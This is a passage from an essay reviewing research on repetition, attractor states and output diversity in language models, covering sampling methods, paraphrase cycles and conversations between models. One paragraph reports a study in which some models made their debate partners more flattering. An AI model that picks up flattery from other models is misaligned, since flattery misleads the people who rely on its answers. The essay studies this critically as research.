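If the return rate *b* rises to 0.05, the share falls to 50 per cent. If *b* is zero, stock prose is an absorbing state and eventually takes over completely. How soon the difference shows depends on the length of the text. The chance that a sentence is stock, *n* sentences after a distinctive one, is

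$$\frac{a}{a+b}\big[1-(1-a-b)^n\big]$$

| Return rate | After 10 sentences | After 20 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 38% | 59% | 80% | 83% |
| 0 | 40% | 64% | 92% | 100% |

Within a paragraph, it hardly matters whether escape is possible. Over a long story it matters a great deal.

If we swap the two rates in the example, only 17 per cent of the text is stock, and a distinctive passage lasts 100 sentences on average. Feedback alone can preserve an unusual voice as well as a dull one, so the third premise also depends on the assumption that stock prose is easier to enter than to leave.

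Real feedback may also change the rates as the text grows. If the chance of escape is 1/2 after the first stock sentence, 1/4 after the second, 1/8 after the third and so on, the text has a 29 per cent chance of never escaping, even though escape is possible at every step.

### Repetition loops

Repetition loops, in which a model keeps writing the same sentence, are the clearest case of falling escape rates. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured the probability a model assigned to the next copy of a sentence that researchers had repeated by hand. The probability rose as the copies accumulated. It also rose in text the model generated itself, where the probability of the word "located" increased with almost every repetition.

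A model that assigns a higher probability to a sentence each time it repeats may be predicting accurately. In human writing, a sentence that has already appeared three times is probably part of a chorus, a form or a computer log, and will appear again. Suppose one text in a thousand is of this kind and repeats its last sentence 95 per cent of the time, while other texts do so 0.1 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor would at first assign a repetition a probability of 0.2 per cent. That would rise to 46 per cent after one repetition and 95 per cent after two.

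*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces self-reinforcement in real models to repetition in the training data. When GPT-2 was trained with "repetition dropout", which stops the model from attending to some of the repeated words in its training text, it still repeated a few phrases clumsily but no longer fell into endless loops. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read text from images, likewise concludes that looping isn't caused only by the sampling method.

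How often a model loops still depends on the sampling method. In the example, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 would loop about as rarely as human writers do. Greedy decoding would loop after a single accidental repetition, because no other sentence would have a probability close to 46 per cent.

### Breaking a loop from inside the model

Du and Tanaka-Ishii tried to stop loops by changing the model's internal state instead of the sampling. They call the problem mode collapse, although it occurs within one text rather than across responses. In their main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base continued the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on the philosopher Heidegger. At a temperature of 0.5, one continuation kept repeating a sentence about the "aestheticization of art".

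A model can loop even when its entropy doesn't fall as the text goes on, so falling entropy can't fully explain looping. When the temperature was adjusted at every token to keep entropy constant, the model still looped if the entropy was set low enough. At a higher setting, verbatim loops became rarer, but the text could still reuse templates or return to the same idea.

A transformer stores vectors for each token it reads or writes, including value vectors, and uses them to process later tokens. Du and Tanaka-Ishii looked for directions in which the value vectors barely changed from one token to the next, and shrank the vectors in any direction where the correlation between successive vectors exceeded 0.8. They expected topic and style to survive because these should persist less strongly than a loop.

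| Setting | Texts without collapse, ordinary sampling | With damping |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7, 1,000 tokens | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy held at 1 nat, 1,000 tokens | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1, 4,000 tokens | 6% | 99% |

Damping randomly chosen directions in the model's state worked less well than damping a few persistent ones. This is good evidence that the persistent directions help to sustain the loops.

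The measure of success is less convincing. Du and Tanaka-Ishii treat the model's predictions at each token as a point in space and count the pairs of points closer together than some distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the count, and if they fill a surface, it quadruples the count. In general, doubling the distance multiplies the count by 2<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the correlation dimension. They counted a text as collapsed if *d* was 8 or less. But damping directly alters the vectors used to compute the predictions, so it might raise *d* without improving the text as much.

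Two language models also judged the texts that had not collapsed, and their scores showed no clear difference between ordinary and damped versions. In the 1,000-token test, GPT-5-mini gave both versions about 6.3 for coherence but only 2.5 and 2.2 for progress, so text that avoids a loop may still fail to progress. The other judge scored both versions above 7 for progress.

### What the figures for headings measure

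Mahapatra's evidence that headings and lists are "absorbing" is how often models use them. OLMo-1B-Instruct, for example, used headings at about 2,097 times the human rate.

That percentage is the model's rate divided by the rate in a sample of its training corpus, Dolma, where headings made up 0.000042 per cent of tokens. If the sample had about 30 million tokens, as Mahapatra's other baseline did, it contained about 13 headings. The model's rate was about 0.09 per cent, or one heading per 1,100 tokens, which is unremarkable for a model answering requests for a "detailed analysis". The other baseline is from the Pile, a corpus where headings were about 800 times as common as in Dolma. Measured against the Pile, the model's rate would be only 2.6 times the human rate.

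Excluding this model also lowers the average from 169 times the baseline to about 8 times. That is still a large excess, though all 15 prompts asked for explanation or analysis.

More importantly for the third premise, a high frequency doesn't show that a state is hard to leave. In the two-state example, stock prose fills 83 per cent of the text because it persists, but it would fill the same share if each sentence had an 83 per cent chance of being stock, whatever came before it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how often a feature starts and stops. They could also add a heading to one of two copies of an unfinished response and check whether the model then writes more headings in that copy than in the other. Mahapatra did neither, and acknowledges that nobody has verified the mechanism causally.

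Mahapatra also concludes that RLHF doesn't worsen the over-use. However, only two of the four pairs of base and post-trained models included RLHF, and over-use rose in one and fell slightly in the other.

### Rewriting the same passage

A model can also build on its own output when someone repeatedly asks it to rewrite a text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase human-written sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The wording settled into a cycle of two versions, although they had expected it to keep wandering further. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between writing that a filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection".

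They measured the cycle by comparing each paraphrase with the one two steps earlier:

$$\tau=1-\text{average edit distance between } T_i \text{ and } T_{i-2}$$

The edit distance is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other, so τ is 1 if the two texts are always identical. For English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 or higher for the Qwen models. A model that barely changed the text would also score highly, but here each version was more similar to the versions two steps away than to the ones immediately before and after it.

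The task makes this cycle likely. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, which rules out a fixed point. The previous version has the right meaning, differs from the current one, and has wording that is already probable under the model, so it is an obvious candidate for the next one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, it settled into a cycle of three versions.

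They then tried to break the cycle on longer passages.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Picking one of four prompts at random each round | The cycle remained |
| Alternating between four models | The cycle remained |
| Raising the temperature | The cycle remained until the text became nonsense |
| A detailed prompt demanding varied grammar | τ fell from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms | τ fell from 0.77 to 0.73 |
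| Random insertions and deletions in 5% of the text | τ fell from 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | τ fell from 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Choosing among the sampled paraphrases at random | Weaker cycle, little loss of meaning |
| Always choosing the most surprising paraphrase | Weaker cycle, more loss of meaning |

By default, the model produced ten paraphrases each round and the researchers kept the most probable one. This selection pulls the process towards familiar wording and probably discards much of the variety that a higher temperature adds, which may explain why choosing a paraphrase at random helped but raising the temperature did not.

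When Wang and colleagues alternated between models, the paraphrases became steadily more predictable to Llama3-8B, even those written by other models. The models apparently share a preference for certain wordings, so a writer can't escape the cycle just by switching models. However, the final versions differed greatly from the human original, and the study didn't measure whether readers would find them blander.

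### Two copies of one model in conversation

The most vivid examples come from conversations between two copies of the same model. In tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), researchers connected two copies and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

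The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations that the company analysed, about 96 times each on average. Some other averages are less representative. For example, a spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses came from one conversation.

In automated safety tests, about 13 per cent of conversations entered the bliss state within 50 turns, even though Claude had a specific task or role. When the two copies could end their conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual talk, so the state depended partly on their being unable to stop.

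Later Claude models end up elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of results from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model:

| Model | Most common topic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
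| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether their behaviour is a performance | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

According to Section 7 of the same summary, 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emoji.

The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), by aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, describes what happened when models from many companies each talked to themselves for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 designed systems and issued numbered revisions of them, while Grok's replies turned into word salad. When asked to talk about climbing, GPT-5.2 began with ordinary advice, then drafted scripts for settling arguments about how gyms grade their routes, and finally got stuck repeating "Grades are local."

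The post also describes something close to a perturbation test, in which a system prompt forbade GPT-5.2 to design protocols, number versions or build decision trees. The conversation began naturally, with remarks on being busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22 it had become a branching decision procedure. When the researchers combined the ban with the topic of climbing, all three runs stayed on climbing, although the talk became very technical. A commenter's friend who climbs compared it to a conversation between people who had "read a lot about climbing but have never actually done it".

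All five prompts offered freedom or openness, and one commenter thought this "hippie-ish" framing might encourage spiritual endings. The poster replied that the climbing prompt had produced similar behaviour, and expected the choice of prompt to affect the results somewhat, but not a lot. Another commenter noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know at once that they were both AIs, and suspected that the experiment had used a different system prompt from the one described. The poster's reply didn't address this. Because the catalogue used only five prompts per model, its findings are best treated as leads for further testing.

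### Different models in conversation

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) is a more controlled study. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker in favour and the other against. The two speakers were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others. Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding and compared where the debates ended.

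When models debated themselves, they started in much the same region, but each drifted towards its own over the turns. The pattern held when both speakers had a neutral role, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them. Ko and Geiping conclude that the endpoints depend on the model, not the topic. But they had first subtracted the average embedding for each topic, which removes most of the effect a topic could have.

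Their score for how well the endpoints separate is also weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. If *W* is a model's spread and *μ* the centre of its endpoints, the score for model A with neighbour B is

$$\frac{W_A+W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and their scores range from 1.50 to 4.08. But the formula can't give less than 1, and it gives 2 for two models with the same centre and spread. Half of the reported scores are below 2. The drift over the turns and the repeated runs are therefore better evidence for separate endpoints than the score.

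When two different models debated, they usually ended closer together than when each debated itself. The gap shrank by 23.6 per cent on average. It shrank most, by 68 per cent, for two small GPT models, and widened slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the partner and 1 means reaching the partner's usual endpoint, Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67.

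Models in mixed pairs also moved sideways, by 73 to 89 per cent of the distance between the two usual endpoints, so they didn't simply meet in the middle. Some of the movement towards the partner may be chance. If a model's debate with itself ended unusually far from the partner's endpoint, its next debate would probably end closer, whoever the partner was. If chance variation is equal in both models and makes up half of the squared distance between their endpoints, a model that ignored its partner would still score about 0.25. A fair baseline would be how far a model's endpoint moves between two debates with itself.

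The models' behaviour gives better evidence that one model can pass a mannerism to another through the text of a conversation alone. Another language model scored each message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than the others did, and its partners did so more when they debated it than when they debated copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

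Pairing a model with a different one may also delay the collapse into repetition. One commenter on the forum catalogue measured repetition by compressing the transcripts, since repetitive text shrinks more. Most transcripts of models talking to themselves shrank by a factor of 9 to 57, while those of mixed pairs shrank by a factor of only 3 to 4. The transcripts may differ in length, which also affects compression, but the gap is large. Mixed pairs can still collapse. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it, and ended up repeating symbols.

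### Why conversations end where they do

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander argues that small biases compound. He compares this to what happened when users asked ChatGPT's image generator to copy a picture hundreds of times. Changes too slight to notice in one copy accumulated until the people in the picture became grotesque caricatures. If Claude has a faint tendency to talk about consciousness, two copies of Claude talking to each other could amplify it in the same way.

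A small bias is not enough, however. Let *x* be the amount of spiritual talk in a message, *r* the share of it that carries over to the reply, and *c* the small amount that each speaker adds:

$$x_{t+1}=r\,x_t+c$$

If *r* is below 1, the talk levels off at *c*/(1 − *r*). With *c* = 1, that level is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 20 when *r* is 0.95. The talk grows without limit only if *r* is 1 or more. A user who changes the subject lowers *r*, which would explain why the same bias is invisible in ordinary use. Ko and Geiping's neutral debates fit the case where *r* is below 1, because the models settled at different levels of support for the proposals and did not become ever more extreme.

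Compounding doesn't explain where the bias comes from. Alexander attributes it to the character that post-training creates. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". This explanation fits the change of topic between Claude generations and the contrast with GPT-5.2, which tends toward procedures. The character would then be the source of the bias that feedback amplifies as the model builds on its own output.

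The poster of the forum catalogue suggests instead that the chat habits may wear off and leave the repetitive behaviour of a base model, because a conversation between two assistants is unlike anything in post-training. The poster tested this on OLMo models saved at different stages of training. Early in SFT, the model repeated short fragments, such as an ever longer chain of postscripts. Later in SFT, it repeated whole paragraphs word for word. After DPO, its conversations were more varied, and late in reinforcement learning, four out of five ended in short, meditative messages such as "Just being. Together."

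The early loops fit the theory that models return to base model behavior, but the meditative endings don't, because they became more common with further training. The theory also can't easily explain why each company's models end up somewhere different. The poster expected that "something more interesting" might be going on.

In *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum writer ranks conversational dynamics as the most likely explanation, followed by the models' preferences and then their limitations. If preferences were the cause, it would follow that GPT-5.2 likes engineering. A commenter on the catalogue objected that local habits could produce the same ending, just as someone can finish a bowl of crisps without wanting to. Claude left conversations early when it could, which is consistent with the objection, at least for the bliss state.

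Another commenter's experiment shows that the amount of earlier text a model can see affects whether it gets stuck in a loop. The commenter fed SmolLM, a very small model, its own output for up to 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. The model kept escaping from its loops when it could see only the last 64 tokens, but with 256 it collapsed by token 15,000 and never recovered. A longer context holds more copies of the repeated pattern, and each copy makes the next more likely.

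### From loops to a single story

A story that a model writes in one go is much less exposed to these loops than a conversation without a purpose, because the request supplies a subject and the model can end the text. The experiments most closely resemble writing a novel chapter by chapter, with each chapter in context when the model writes the next, or revising a draft many times. The paraphrasing study suggests that later revisions of such a draft may mostly swap one familiar wording for another.

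Nobody has measured how often the prose within a single story shifts from distinctive to stock, or how often it shifts back. Readers could label the sentences of many stories as distinctive or stock and count the shifts in each direction. If 1 per cent of stock sentences were followed by a distinctive one, readers would need about 2,500 stock sentences to see 25 returns and estimate the rate to within roughly 20 per cent. Existing measurements of entropy over long texts don't give these rates, and for base models they mostly show entropy rising, whereas in a loop it falls.

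Some loops also produce text that few people write, such as covenants in honour of an imaginary colour or thousands of spiral emoji in one conversation. Feedback made these texts repetitive but not typical, so they are much better evidence that models lose range as they build on their own output than that models drift towards the average. A story that opens in a strong, unusual voice might even keep that voice because it is already in the context, just as Claude Haiku's partners picked up its mannerisms.

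## Changing how text is sampled or requested

Someone using a finished model can change the sampling settings and the prompt, but not what the model learned in training. Sampling settings adjust the probabilities the model computes for the next token, while a new prompt changes the context from which it computes them. Most of the variety that researchers have recovered without retraining has come from changing the prompt.

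### Why temperature is a blunt tool

Raising the temperature makes rare words more likely, whether they are surprising in a good way or simply wrong. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 poor tokens share the remaining 0.01, so that each has a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 2, the sampling routine takes the square root of every probability before rescaling. The poor tokens' share becomes

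$$\frac{10{,}000\times\sqrt{10^{-6}}}{\sqrt{0.99}+10{,}000\times\sqrt{10^{-6}}}=\frac{10}{10.995}\approx 91\%$$

The good token is still about a thousand times as likely as any one of the others, but there are 10,000 of them. Smaller increases also do damage, because a text contains many such choices.

| Temperature | Share of the poor tokens | Chance of 20 such choices without a poor token |
|---|---|---|
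| 1 | 1% | 82% |
| 1.2 | 9% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 50% | about one in a million |
| 2 | 91% | practically zero |

Real distributions are rarely this extreme, but tests on stories show the same pattern. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B write 512 stories for each prompt. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, the Vendi score of all the stories rose from 6.45 to 7.06. But the share of stories that came close to the model's usual quality fell from 75 to 52 per cent, and the score for those stories rose only from 6.26 to 6.32. At a temperature of 3 the text became incoherent, even with sampling limited to the 20 most probable tokens.

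Temperature affects a story's wording, and it changes the idea only when it happens to alter a word the plot depends on, such as the one that names the setting in the opening sentence.

### What truncation keeps

Truncation removes some tokens, usually the improbable ones, before the next one is sampled. The last column of this table shows the result of applying four common truncation rules to the example above, after the temperature has been raised to 2.

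| Method | Tokens it keeps | Share of poor tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with k = 50 | The 50 most probable | 5% |
| Nucleus sampling (top-p), with p = 0.9 | The most probable, until together they have 90% of the probability | 90% |
| Locally typical sampling, at 0.9 | Those whose surprisal is closest to the entropy, until together they have 90% | 100% |
| Min-p, at 0.1 | Those at least a tenth as probable as the top token | 0% |

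Nucleus sampling fails here because the good token has only 9 per cent of the probability at this temperature, so it also keeps about 8,900 poor tokens to reach its probability threshold. At a temperature of 1, it would keep only the good token.

Locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues proposed in 2023, can also remove the most probable token. In the sentence about the cat, the entropy is 1.75 bits. "Sofa" (2 bits) is closer to that than "mat" (1 bit), so a strict setting keeps "sofa" and drops "mat". In the example with 10,000 poor tokens, the method keeps the poor tokens at a temperature of 2 because they are the typical ones.

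The example suits min-p because a wide gap separates the good token from the rest. Suppose someone asks for a random US state, and the model gives California a probability of 0.6 and each of the other 49 states about 0.008. Min-p at 0.1 removes all 49, while nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps California and 37 others.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p and reported that it consistently beat other sampling methods in quality and diversity, most clearly over nucleus sampling at high temperatures. Many open-source programs adopted min-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-analysed the evidence and found that min-p was largely indistinguishable from other samplers given the 95 per cent confidence intervals. It concluded that min-p doesn't improve quality, diversity or the trade-off between them.

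Both papers could be partly right. Min-p does keep very unlikely tokens out of a text at a temperature of 2, as the example shows, but nucleus sampling can do the same at a lower temperature. A fair comparison tests each method at its own best temperature.

### Good and bad tokens side by side

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, made that kind of comparison and argue that no rule of this type can do well, because the fault lies in the probabilities. They define two quantities for a prompt with a set *V* of valid responses. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to *V*. Diversity is the effective number of valid responses, as a share of all of them:

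$$\text{diversity}=\frac{e^{H(\text{response}\,\mid\,\text{valid})}}{|V|}$$

A model that always names a real US state, but picks evenly among only five, has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 0.1.

They then define two kinds of calibration, either of which a model can lack. A model is order-calibrated if every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses that begin with it. A model can be perfectly order-calibrated but poorly shape-calibrated, as in the California example.

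One experiment tested whether token rank separates good story openings from bad ones. Qwen3.5-35B began each story with "In" and was forced to continue with a token from far down its ranking. The model then completed the story greedily, and a judge model scored the result out of 10, with 9 as the threshold for validity. The token ranked 507th led to a story that opened "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" and scored 10. The 508th was a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, and scored 5. "Darth", at rank 35,007, led to a good story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle. Any cutoff by rank therefore has to discard good openings or admit bad ones.

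The trade-off got worse over three successive tokens, the furthest the researchers could test. They also prove that such losses multiply. If staying valid removes a tenth of the remaining good continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 0.5 per cent are left. Larger models did only slightly better across nine sizes of Qwen, Llama and Olmo.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an "oracle" that used the judge's labels to allow only valid tokens at the first two steps, to see how much diversity a better sampling rule could recover. For the ordinary methods, they tried many settings and took the most diverse result with validity of at least 0.8.

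| Method | Average embedding distance | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Nucleus | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The oracle's lead over top-k is small compared with the variation in the results, which is about ±0.15. The oracle also seems to have sampled uniformly from the valid tokens, so some of its lead may come from flattening the probabilities rather than from better filtering.

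To study shape, they used tasks where they could list every valid answer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named a random state, a cutoff set using the correct number of valid tokens at each step gave perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the states above everything else, and the usual rules failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. Sequences of random digits were harder, especially longer ones. A second theorem covers models whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. For such a model to be almost always valid, its diversity must at least halve at every step that offers a choice.

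The theorem is less discouraging for writers than it sounds, because it concerns a share of all valid texts. Suppose ten words would be valid at each of 100 steps, and the model effectively uses three. It covers a tiny share of the 10<sup>100</sup> valid texts, but that share still contains about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> texts. The definition doesn't distinguish different stories from rewordings of one story, which is the difference that matters to a reader.

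Shape calibration is also an odd ideal for prose. It requires every valid text to be equally likely, but people write some stories far more often than others, so a model that matched human writing exactly would fail the test. The judge was instructed to be "nitpicky" and may count deliberate strangeness as an error. It gave 8 to a story that opens "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards", so the story counted as invalid.

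The order problem remains, though, because a rule that uses only probabilities can't separate "Inebriated" from its neighbour. Locally typical sampling has the same limitation, even though it doesn't cut by rank. The stories also show that forcing a rare token changes the subject, but the model then continues in its usual manner. Of the 11 stories the paper prints, three feature a clock and two have a heroine called Elara.

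### Asking for several responses at once

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose alongside their theory of typicality bias, changes the prompt and leaves the sampling routine as it is. The user or a program prompts the model for, say, five responses, each with a stated probability, and then draws one of them. In a stricter version, the model is told to give only responses with a stated probability below some threshold, such as 0.10. Lower thresholds gave more varied results.

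They tested it on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each prompt. The responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompts, measured by embedding distance. People then rated how different the two responses in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), comparing plots for stories, style for poems, and the set-up and punchline for jokes.

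| Task | One response per request | A list of responses | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain for jokes but added almost nothing for stories, where the probabilities seem to have helped. The standard version lowered quality a little, mostly in smaller models. Larger models gained more range, and their quality improved when the prompt also asked them to reason first.

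In the examples, ordinary prompts for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three about a woman called Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized Sampling produced one about a friend who emailed to say he was moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables. The ideas are new, but all three stories describe an event by saying what it was not, as one of the Elara stories does ("No note, no hurried text"). The email contained no "sorry for the short notice" and no "I'll miss you", the star's end "wasn't a violent explosion", and the music stopped with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal".

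Zhang and colleagues argue that the method works because a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution will most likely give something like the distribution it learned before post-training. As evidence, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large web corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

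The method may work for simpler reasons. When five stories share one response, the model writes the fifth with the other four in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. A plain list has this advantage too. Asking for responses with a probability below 0.10 also tells the model to be unusual, and might work just as well without the number. The method could therefore succeed even if the theory about typicality bias were wrong.

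Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested whether the probabilities add anything. They asked for every answer the model could think of, with or without probabilities, and added up the quality of the distinct answers as a percentage of the highest possible total. These are the results for 50 answers to each open-ended prompt:

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
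| User's message asks for all answers | 10.00 | 11.01 |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.24 | 8.65 |
| System prompt asks for all answers | 8.91 | 7.30 |
| The same, with probabilities (the original wording) | 9.05 | 7.30 |

Asking for probabilities made almost no difference in the system prompt and lowered the score in the user's message. Liu and colleagues conclude that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as a plain list, if not worse. But many of their prompts call for short answers such as titles and jokes, and the human ratings for jokes were also similar for the two methods. The comparison is weaker evidence about stories, where the human ratings did differ.

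Asking for long lists can also lower the quality of the answers. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt from models picked at random. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for lists gave 27.8 distinct answers, but their quality averaged 3.7 and fell as each list went on. On another set of prompts, answers in lists were about a third as long as those requested one at a time.

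### Supplying the variety from outside

A prompt can also supply the randomness. The simplest version adds a string of random characters and tells the model to base its response on them. This works with a model that has already been trained, because the model follows an instruction about the string, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues used their seeds during training. Persona prompts instead tell the model to answer as someone drawn from a large collection of invented people.

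Geng and colleagues compared these methods with their own, Gacha Decoding. For a story, the model first names up to four decisions to make, such as the setting or the narrator. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision based on that choice, and so on. After a final random pick among eight complete ideas, it writes the story. With four decisions and exactly 32 options for each, there would be more than eight million possible paths.

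The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 responses per prompt. Range is a Vendi score that counts only responses whose quality is at least 95 per cent of the average for ordinary responses. For stories, range is averaged over eight attributes, such as premise, tone and ending.

| Method | Range, stories | Quality, stories (out of 20) | Stories good enough to count | Range, chat requests |
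|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.5 | 15.2 | 80% | 1.8 |
| List | 5.7 | 11.8 | 19% | 7.9 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 6.9 | 14.1 | 47% | 4.1 |
| Random string | 6.1 | 16.5 | 97% | 2.9 |
| Persona | 8.4 | 15.7 | 84% | 5.5 |
| Gacha Decoding | 11.8 | 17.3 | 98% | 13.1 |

Lists worked well for chat but badly for stories, which helps explain why the two earlier studies disagreed. Random strings did not lower quality, but they added little variety. Gacha Decoding more than doubled the variety of the stories, and the judge model rated them above ordinary ones. However, it needs about seven model calls per story, and it reduced the share of valid responses to chat requests from 95 to 80 per cent.

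The dice are essential, because Claude favoured the options in the middle when it had to choose at random from its own lists. The range of its stories then fell from 10.1 to 6.8 in a test with 128 responses. The range hardly depends on the model's own entropy, though. GPT-OSS-120B scored 9.2 for stories with greedy decoding and 9.4 at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, the context determines every token, so a model with low entropy per token can still produce a wide range of stories if the context is varied at random.

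The measure favors methods that use prompts, because the instructions named the same eight attributes that the researchers later scored. The rival prompts also named them, so they had the same advantage. The score doesn't cover anything outside the list, including sentence rhythm. For a horror story set in a Singapore apartment block, only Gacha Decoding produced stories in the second person. But its sample begins like those from ordinary prompting and Verbalized Sampling, with someone taking a suspiciously cheap flat. It also describes the water there as "Not foul—full", which is the same habit of negation.

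In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) automate the advice in the prompt. They trained a small model to write a short "primer" for each request and left the answering model unchanged. Asked to describe the first thing a time traveller notices, the answering model described an iridescent sky when it had no primer. When a primer told it to focus on a single object that shouldn't exist in that era, it described an obsidian tablet threaded with glowing metal.

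The primer was trained only with Qwen3-8B, but it also worked with much larger models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the average number of distinct kinds of response among 64 responses to a prompt from 2.8 to 28.5. Judged quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3 out of 100, though the judge's criteria included "surprise", so the quality score partly rewards novelty.

This study also measured style by comparing how often responses used function words such as "the" and "of". Primed responses stayed closer to Qwen3-8B's ordinary style than responses from two versions of the model that the researchers had trained directly for diversity. Albalak and colleagues present this as a strength because it suggests that priming changes the content and not just the surface, but it is a limitation for anyone who wants a new voice. The researchers also accept that a primer can only bring out abilities the answering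 model already has.

Including sample passages in the prompt is a more direct way to change the voice. Two pages of short, dry sentences should make similar sentences more probable in the response, and in the debates between models, mannerisms spread through context alone. But if every request includes the same passage, the responses may all share its voice, so a user who wants varied responses as well as a distinctive voice has to vary the passages or combine them with another source of variety. The model may also copy the sample's phrases and subject. None of the comparisons above included this method, so its effect on quality is unknown.

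Another option is to vary the model by prompt. Liu and colleagues found that none of 18 open models gave the best set of answers to every prompt. Always using the best overall model scored 23.8 per cent on their measure, while choosing the best model for each prompt in hindsight scored 33.0 per cent. A program they trained to predict the best model for each prompt scored 26.3 per cent.

### Mixing a base model with a tuned one

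If a base model writes varied text and a tuned model writes good text, a program could use both models as it generates. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite two 2025 proposals for doing this: base-aligned model collaboration (Wang, Yang and colleagues) and conformative decoding (Peeperkorn and colleagues).

The formula for preference tuning shows what a simple mixture could achieve. Suppose a program multiplies the two models' probabilities for a whole response, giving the tuned model a weight of *w* and its reference model a weight of 1 − *w*. If the tuned model is the best possible one for its reward, then

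$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-w}\,\pi^*(y)^{w}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the model that training would have produced with a KL penalty of β/*w* instead of β. In the earlier example, where tuning at β = 0.1 turned a 62 per cent majority into 99.3 per cent, a mixture with *w* = 0.5 would choose the majority's response 92 per cent of the time, and one with *w* = 0.1 would choose it 62 per cent of the time, as the judges did. So mixing can undo the exaggeration of small preferences without retraining.

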